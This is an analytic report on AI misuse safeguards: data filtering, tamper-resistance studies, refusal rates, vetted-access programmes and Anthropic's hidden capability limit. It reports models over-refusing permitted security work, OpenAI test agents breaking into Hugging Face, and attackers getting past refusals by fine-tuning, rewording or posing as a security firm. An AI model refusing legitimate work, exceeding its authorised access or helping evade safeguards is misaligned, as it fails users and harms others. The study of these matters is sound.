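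O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands, but they expect the data to be harder to get. The quiz they used, others like it, and the matching collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. If they are right, filtering is a much more serious obstacle for an amateur than for a state laboratory, which has its own experts and documents.

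The protection is much weaker where the missing data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI and SecureBio, showed this with protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights and rely on filtering the training data for safety. The makers of the biological model Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

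The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. The larger ones became clearly worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins but stayed just as good on other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80. An attacker wouldn't need experts to write the protein sequences, because they are in public databases.

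Developers can strengthen a filter by also training the model to do worse on the filtered subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models on text with most medical documents removed, and after every 50 ordinary steps they added one reverse step, which adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

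| Size of model | Filtering alone | Filtering and reverse steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 521 million weights | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with the size of the model, and general knowledge declined little, though knowledge of biology declined somewhat. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. The figure is much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two experiments measured different things. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them.

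### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before training, which is the most expensive part of making a model. Many researchers have therefore tried to protect finished models by training them either to "unlearn" a subject or to keep refusing harmful requests after someone has tampered with them.

Inventors of these methods often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. This is probably because training a finished model mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so a little more training uncovers it.

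The inventors of a defence also choose which attacks to test it against, which can make their results flattering. A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, or against the same attack with different settings. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *TamperBench* by subjecting 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering and searching through 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences built in. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a criminal has little use for a model that has lost its general abilities.

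At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. The study tested whether models would still refuse, not whether the models lacked harmful knowledge, so the result doesn't count against filtering training data. But it is a good reason to distrust any claim of tamper resistance that only the inventor has tested.

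### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering virology out of a model's training data withholds it from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A company could train one model with the knowledge and one without it, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic.

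One method adds small modules throughout the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the training always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the network only about half the time. Ordinary text trains mainly the shared part. Most of the virology knowledge therefore collects in the virology module, and deleting that module removes it.

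The team tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When the team deleted a module, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model trained without such text, but it kept nearly all of its general knowledge. It also resisted retraining about as well as a model trained without such text, and much better than one that had unlearned the subject after training. The same pattern held in models of up to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models with and without the knowledge widened with size.

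Modular training did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. A filter can remove only the documents that have been labelled as dangerous. When the team labelled just half of the data, the filtered model still predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could be a large practical advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But 60% is still far from zero, although some of it probably reflects only a command of ordinary scientific English.

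A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, and offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers. People who download the public version would have to teach the model the deleted knowledge again, because none of it would be hidden in the weights. How hard that would be is uncertain, because the team's simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train with. The team also measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do, and doesn't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

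It is also unknown whether the results of these tests hold for much larger models. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model tested. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using the underlying technique on a model with 32 billion weights, but to remove bad behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

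The dangerous part of biology is mostly precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model that drafts contracts or writes software doesn't need them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked in their experiment but had failed in others that tried to prevent toxic output. A model can learn to produce rude text from almost any collection of human writing, but it can't guess the details of a laboratory method.

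Hacking has more in common with ordinary programming. Finding a security hole, like finding a bug, requires understanding what a program does and noticing what its author overlooked. A developer could filter hacking manuals out of the training data, but the model would still learn most of the skill from normal code. Filtering out the code as well would ruin one of the abilities that customers value most. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss also suggested that fixing a model's general weaknesses for honest programmers helps hackers too.

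Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit skills like hacking that are closely tied to useful ones. The modular experiment doesn't answer it, because its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers and the test measured how well the model predicted other such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at breaking into a network.

Filtering would also do little about some of the most common harms. Fraud and propaganda mostly require fluent writing, which every language model has to learn. Developers of image models can keep abuse images out of the training data, and should, but offenders already supply the missing data by fine-tuning these models with pictures they have of their victims.

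### What developers of open models do

Few developers of open models report using any of these defences. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, Casper and colleagues chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documents for each one's most downloaded model. The count dates from October 2025.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of 10 |
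|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

The documentation for six of the models mentions training data, but it doesn't always describe a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Alibaba and Google give the subject one to three sentences in their documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and only IBM has a section on it, for Granite 3.3. Some of the other developers describe safety training at a later stage. The only model that its developer tested after tampering was gpt-oss. The documentation for DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentions none of the five safeguards. Other researchers had linked six image and video models to deepfakes, and the developers of only two of these mention selecting data for safety, both briefly.

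A developer may do more than it writes down, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating the count as a ranking. Practice has changed since then, at least at Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in stages. But a customer or a government can't rely on a safeguard that nobody has described. One attempt at filtering reportedly had little effect on gpt-oss. Developers usually publish too little about what they removed to explain why filtering works in one model and not in another.

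Developers also disagree about when a model is too dangerous to release openly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard, so one company can openly release a model that another would consider too risky. The paper gives the example of Meta, which had a safety framework but released the weights of its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against it. The French developer Mistral had only a system for moderating what users type.

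Commercial incentives explain some of this. A developer that filters its training data pays for the work and gets a model that knows less, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. The developer also may not find out that a filter has failed until the end of a training run, and may then have to pay for another.

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems. A filter on training data has to work in every language the model reads, and on images and video as well as text. Models can sometimes work out facts that none of their training documents state, so a dangerous ability might emerge from harmless material. Researchers can hide a watermark in the weights to help them recognise models derived from theirs, but ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make it undetectable. There is still no standard way to test a model against the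 full range of tampering, so developers can't easily compare defences.

### Could these defences end the dispute?

If open models could be made hard enough to misuse, much of the argument over open weights would disappear. Amodei objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, not to open weights as such. A company could publish a model that lacks detailed knowledge of virology, and nearly everyone who wants open weights, including start-ups, hospitals and speakers of minority languages, would lose little or nothing. Virologists could apply for the complete version.

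Some evidence supports this hope. In all three experiments that compared models of different sizes, removing a subject had a bigger effect on larger models. Restoring the knowledge also took more computing power as the protein models grew, and an attacker retraining a model as big as Kimi K3 would need far more hardware than these experiments used. Serious research on filtering for open models is only a few years old, and the best results are recent.

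One reason for pessimism is that these defences are cheap to remove. Researchers have undone or could undo the best ones so far for less than the price of a laptop, and in some cases less than that of a good pair of shoes. Making removal more expensive wouldn't necessarily help, because one group could assemble the data, pay for the retraining and share the stripped model for everyone else to download. A defence that would stop 99% of attackers working alone could therefore fail completely once the other 1% share their work.

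Filtering may also become less effective as models improve, in ways the experiments couldn't measure. A model that reads and reasons well can make more use of a paper in its prompt, and filtering doesn't protect against information supplied that way. Casper and colleagues don't know whether models that learn more from each document will need ever stricter filters. Every leading developer would also have to filter, because a terrorist who finds that one open model lacks virology knowledge will download another that has it.

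It seems that an open model can't be made hard to misuse for hacking, since nobody has shown how to remove that skill without also removing the ability to program. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising for biology, because good data for restoring the knowledge are hard to collect, few people would dare to publish them, and an amateur who could follow a chatbot's instructions might be unable to retrain it. Such a filter could delay misuse even if it can't stop a capable state, and it uses less than 1% of the computing power for training. Filtering is therefore worth doing before any open release of a strong model, but it doesn't yet justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it.

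## Whom do the operators' refusals stop?

An operator's refusals make the public safer only if they stop the people who would do harm. Trained refusals and classifiers both depend mostly on the text of a request.

The text of a request is poor evidence of who is asking. Someone who finds a strange program on a company server may ask a model how the program survives a restart, and an attacker who wants to write such a program may ask the same question. Unlike the first person, the attacker doesn't have permission to work on the computer, but can lie about it. The GTG-1002 hackers got help from Claude by posing as a security firm.

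Ben Pouladian, an NVIDIA investor who writes about the AI industry, ran into these filters while preparing an introduction to biotechnology. As far as he can tell, they score the text without any information about the user's job, and operators don't publish the threshold for flagging a request. In July 2026 Anthropic warned him in a notice that its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag routine coding, security or biology work. Anthropic also said that the safeguards allowed it to release a more capable model sooner.

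### A base-rate example

An operator can tighten a filter so that it flags even slightly suspicious requests. This stops more attackers, but also more honest users. Because honest users far outnumber attackers, even a fairly accurate filter will flag more honest users than attackers.

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about computer security a day, of which attackers send 100. All these numbers are invented.

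| Setting | Attackers' requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Innocent share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 of 100 | 200 of 99,900 (0.2%) | 77% |
| Medium | 90 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 (2%) | 96% |
| Strict | 99 of 100 | 9,990 of 99,900 (10%) | 99% |

On the medium setting, the filter flags 90% of attackers' requests and only 2% of honest ones, but 96% of the requests it flags are honest.

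That percentage doesn't show that the filter is bad. The number of extra honest requests the operator refuses for each extra attacker's request matters more. Moving from loose to medium blocks 30 more of the attackers' requests and about 1,800 more honest ones, or 60 honest requests for each attacker's. Moving from medium to strict blocks 888 more honest requests for each additional attacker's. An operator might reasonably accept that ratio to keep someone from getting help with a pandemic virus, but it would be absurd for phishing emails, which criminals can write without help.

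The table also overstates the filter's protection because it treats each request separately, when an attacker whose request fails can reword it. If each wording had an independent chance of passing the medium setting, an attacker with three tries would have a 27% chance of getting at least one through. Real tries aren't independent, and an operator that notices them can ban the account. But an attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did, or download an open model, so the filter mainly stops attackers who give up easily.

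Honest users can reword their requests too. How much time they lose depends on the work and on whether they can use another model.

### Refusals in a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI measured wrong refusals in real defensive work. They analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional hackers. The organisers had authorised the contest, so the team counted every refusal as a mistake.

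The answers came from three models released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Overall, the students got 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. The count includes vague answers that avoided useful detail.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Contains a security term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
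| Contains no such term | 11.2% |
| Mentions authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Doesn't mention it | 11.6% |
| Hardening a system (changing its settings to make it harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing security holes | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused requests with security terms 2.72 times as often as other requests, but the words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained small programs to predict the refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. A program given only whether a request contained security terms or mentioned authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse whatever resembles a harmful request,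 and much defensive work resembles one.

Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't. When the team removed such explanations and kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to distrust these claims because attackers often make them. This could be a serious problem for automated security agents, whose standing instructions usually state that they have permission, because an agent may leave the job undone after a refusal when a person could reword the request.

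Several of these figures are less reliable than they look. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. When three of them read 200 answers, they found refusals in 35%, while the search had found them in 50%. The true rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, but it is hard to say by how much, because a sample with refusals in half its answers can't be typical of a collection with 12.2%.

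Some of the groups are also small. The published percentages imply that only about ten of the 2,390 requests both used a security term and mentioned authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate for that combination probably means about five refusals. The 43.8% rate for hardening could come from as few as seven refusals in 16 requests.

The 2.72 figure compares different requests, not the same requests worded differently, and those that mention exploits may also ask for riskier things. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. The contest allowed this, but there is good reason for a model to be cautious about such a request.

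The study includes no requests from real attackers, so it can't show whether the models refused attackers more often than defenders. Campbell and colleagues also set out to compare each team's refusals with its contest score but report no result, so we don't know whether the refusals harmed the students. The study is good evidence that models wrongly refuse defenders and that the problem is worst in work that resembles an attack, but it doesn't give a refusal rate for 2026 because its models are now two years old.

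### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the problem affected a real company during an emergency. On 9 July AI agents began breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Over about four days they took tens of thousands of actions and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the language models it uses to sort security alerts.

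Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, they first sent the logs to leading hosted models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the operators' safeguards blocked the requests. No student in the competition had been refused help with logs, but Hugging Face's logs contained a live attack, and the company was using newer models with stricter safeguards.

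The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that "refused a large part of that work".

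When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted they were its own. OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking skills, with their refusals reduced for the test, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The main one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was a research model for internal use only. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI discovered its responsibility. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

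### The lessons people drew

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a capable model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and promised to report the problem to the operators. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He called closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may flag the defender's account or refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue has first-hand experience, but he also has an interest in this conclusion because his business is built on open models.

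In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who publishes the newsletter *The Batch*, argues that the incident reversed the usual story, in which closed models protect people from attacks made with open ones. A closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help defend against it because of their guardrails, and an open model helped. Ng still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests and detailed directions for harming people. But he thinks developers should worry less about making the tool safe and more about whether people use it responsibly, as they would with a hammer.

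David Sacks thought the refusals made American models less competitive, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) notes that this claim rests on the developer's word and that the work reportedly cost $250.

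Ng's version leaves out the important detail that the models that attacked Hugging Face lacked the controls OpenAI's customers encounter. They had reduced refusals and no production classifiers, so they were closer to a downloaded model than to the product OpenAI sells. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that claim, but even if it is wrong, the attack does not show that those safeguards failed, because OpenAI had switched them off.

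GLM-5.2 is no better than Claude at distinguishing attackers from defenders. It helped Hugging Face because it helps almost anyone, and in SaferAI's tests it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Pouladian, who favors open models, concedes this point to Amodei.

Sacks's argument is strongest where open and closed models are equally good. Claude's refusal to read attack logs kept Hugging Face's defenders from using it, but would hardly have slowed an attacker who could download GLM-5.2. The case for refusing is stronger where closed models are far ahead, as they were in July at turning known flaws into working attacks. An operator could relax its refusals as open models catch up. But if every operator did this, the least cautious developer of a strong open model would set the standard for all of them.

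One breach is also weak evidence of the usual effect of refusals. Hugging Face has AI specialists and the hardware to run GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion weights. A hospital under attack probably has neither, so it may do better with a hosted model that refuses some requests than with an open model it can't run. Nobody has counted the investigations in which hosted models helped without trouble. Hugging Face's disclosure includes no estimate of how much time the company lost to the refusals.

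Outside security, there is even less evidence of serious losses. Pouladian admits that he finished his biotechnology introduction and kept paying for Claude. He was asked twice for a drug or climate team whose product had changed because of a refusal, and he couldn't name one. He wants operators to publish their thresholds and how often they flag ordinary work. Publishing the error rate seems more useful and less risky, because customers could use it to estimate how much work they stand to lose. Exact thresholds could help attackers test their wording. Only the operators have the logs needed to calculate the error rate.

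### Giving vetted users more

An operator can avoid some wrong refusals by learning who its users are. In the invented example, suppose security professionals send 5,000 of the honest requests and the medium filter flags 1,000 of them, about half of its wrong refusals. If the operator vets the people who send 4,000 of those requests and stops filtering them, wrong refusals fall from 1,998 to about 1,200. The filter still catches 90 of the attackers' 100 requests, provided no attacker passes the vetting.

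Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for computer security.

| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 200 organisations that Anthropic has invited | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals with a legitimate purpose | Anthropic's models without certain safeguards against hacking |
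| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved organisations and adults | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra too, and models specialised in hacking |

Anthropic started Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. In June it invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and health-care organisations, which each had to meet security requirements first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview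 to more partners*. The second group reportedly included Samsung, the payment network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

OpenAI's programme is open to many more people. It began in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes plans to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By November, individuals applying for Daybreak Blue needed a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and some safeguards still apply to every member. Daybreak Red is closed to individual applicants, with a few exceptions.

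In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) lists intended recipients including local governments, community banks, water and electricity systems, and maintainers of open-source software. This could help some defenders who would otherwise be too small or too poor to join.

### What the vetted users have found

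Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 security holes that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 holes in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox users who install the updates benefit, and Anthropic achieved this without giving attackers the model.

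Anthropic also ran its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be genuine and 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high or critical holes that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

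Outsiders were less impressed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the holes had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. In September, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public list of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security holes. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but its list contained 2,736, of which 202 were marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. In its summary, Anthropic reported 421 fixes, more than twice as many as in the list. Claude rated 91.5% of the holes high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity still considers such models very useful for finding holes.

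OpenAI's results show a similar delay. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, the security firm Trail of Bits reports flaws to open-source projects and helps repair them. On 25 October the project had 1,995 findings, 679 written fixes and 466 fixes accepted by maintainers, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The share of findings fixed is much higher than on Anthropic's list, possibly because maintainers can act faster on a finished fix than on a report. But the two companies count findings differently, which may explain part of the gap.

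Others have confirmed some Daybreak members' results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team found six security holes in the software of MikroTik's network routers, and that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible holes they assessed. The reviewers used models from several companies, however, so OpenAI can't take all the credit.

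These figures don't show how many attacks the programmes prevented. They also don't show what the same defenders would have found with the best open model, which is the comparison that matters for judging restricted release.

### Who is left out

Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and does security research as a hobby, used Daybreak Blue to find a severe vulnerability that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that the model needed two hours. The maintainers fixed the vulnerability, and nobody is known to have exploited it. Justicz would not have found it through a programme that admitted only large companies.

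Justicz also told Fernholz that he joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. An attacker could do the same with a stolen licence or even their own. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but also students, hobbyists, and volunteers who can't easily prove that they do security work. Filters pose the same dilemma, although an operator that knows a person's identity and history has better evidence than a single request provides.

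Members don't necessarily get the strongest model either. Justicz complained that OpenAI had recently made Daybreak Blue worse at finding security holes. On OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue members get the same refusals as everyone else. Companies also need a separate partnership to build Daybreak into a product for their customers. Other professionals complained to Fernholz that they have to work within these limits while attackers use open models with the safeguards removed.

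Shutting out bug hunters may harm security less than these complaints suggest. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so admitting ten times as many bug hunters would mostly lengthen the queue unless the newcomers also supplied good fixes. People searching their own software are an exception, since they can fix what they find.

Exclusion harms defenders more during an attack, when they can't wait for approval. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a report on the incident, argues in an article for the training organisation SANS that security managers' fallback should be a model they have already tested, not an exception process.

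Joining Daybreak earlier would have solved only part of Hugging Face's problem. Members still send their data to OpenAI's servers, and membership doesn't guarantee that OpenAI won't keep any of it. Hugging Face's logs contained attack data and references to stolen credentials. A company with the necessary hardware therefore has good reason to keep an open model ready for such work, even if a hosted one would never refuse it.

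## Do operators' controls make people trust AI less, and does that reduce safety?

Some critics of restricted release think that operators' controls backfire, including the ones that stop attackers. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Operators set their limits in private and can change them at will.
2. Users can't check which limits apply to them, or whose interests the limits serve.
3. Users who run into wrong refusals, or who learn of hidden changes, trust the operator less.
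4. They move to models with fewer limits and stop taking the operator's warnings seriously.
5. The public therefore ends up less safe than it would be with fewer controls.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. Customers may keep paying a company they distrust because its product is the best, and those who leave may still trust the company but have found a cheaper rival.

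### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, but has extra classifiers. When these flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic's apps showed the user a notice. According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

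Anthropic also added a safeguard that users couldn't see, for requests for help with building frontier language models, such as work on chip design or on systems that spread training over many chips. Fable answered these requests rather than refusing them or passing them on, but Anthropic made the answers worse. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original description, which gives three example methods: changing the prompt, light fine-tuning, and "steering vectors", which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

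Anthropic had the safeguard because it thought Fable might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable precautions. It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers who worried Anthropic most were the most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the uproar, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what gets past it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release Fable quickly and, it believed, with very few false positives.

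This makes some sense, because a rival laboratory that sees a block will reword its request, while one that gets a mediocre answer may conclude that Fable isn't very good at the job. But an honest user whom the classifier flags by mistake will conclude the same thing.

Within two days Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result while Anthropic refined the classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

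Anthropic stopped concealing the limit but kept it in place. It later added a similar classifier to Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

### What users couldn't check

In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov explains why a hidden mistake is worse than a visible one. Users can work around a wrong refusal when they see it, but they can't tell a secretly weakened answer from the result of a hard problem or a badly written prompt. They therefore look for the fault in their own work, and they pay full price for the answer.

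Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers ten people get each day, and each person spends eight hours looking for a mistake that isn't there. They lose 80 hours in total. A broader, visible safeguard might wrongly block 200 people a day, who each need six minutes to switch to another model. They lose 20 hours in total, even though the visible safeguard makes twenty times as many mistakes. The comparison changes if the other model can't do the job, which might happen to a biologist.

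The hidden safeguard also gave anyone who got a poor answer about training a model reason to wonder whether Anthropic had spoiled it, even if the safeguard hadn't acted. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% couldn't settle the question because only Anthropic could check it and because, as mkotlikov points out, it measured how often the safeguard acted, not how often it acted on the wrong person.

Users also couldn't tell whose interests the safeguard served. Anthropic gave a safety reason, but a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors might have adopted the same rule. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. In his view, this would advance the frontier and worsen the imbalance of power. Anthropic could answer that it takes more precautions than some rivals,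 but the safeguard, as described, depended on the subject of a request, regardless of how careful the developer was.

Critics learned all this from Anthropic's own document. Goldman fairly complains that the passage was a paragraph buried in 319 pages, but an operator that had published nothing might have escaped the uproar. Unfortunately, other operators could conclude that they should disclose less. Users do sometimes notice undisclosed changes. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code and made it worse.

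### Testers who couldn't fully test the model

Professional evaluators also had trouble, mostly because of Fable's visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes the problems four of them had.

Artificial Analysis, which had access before the launch, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable came first with those answers included in the score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. Claude Code recorded the switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, which the testers had to search to find out which model had done the work. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over.

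Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable, one that included Opus 4.8's fallback answers and one that counted refusals as failures. Fable's overall score barely changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Both science scores are accurate, the higher one for customers who switch on the fallback and the lower one for those who don't.

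ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable because it didn't want to give Anthropic its secret questions. Anthropic required every Fable user to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

These cases support the claim that outsiders can't fully check what an operator sells. Any score also goes out of date when the operator adjusts its classifiers. But the evaluators could tell where Fable had been replaced, because each switch left a trace. If Anthropic had also secretly weakened the answers to science questions, Vals AI would have published one misleading number instead of two informative ones.

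### Who should decide

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, thinks the reversal did not fix the main problem. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that the people running the leading laboratories are mostly thoughtful. His complaint about Anthropic is that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He argues that a company that controls access to the best models comes to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder, and that good intentions cannot replace a system of government.

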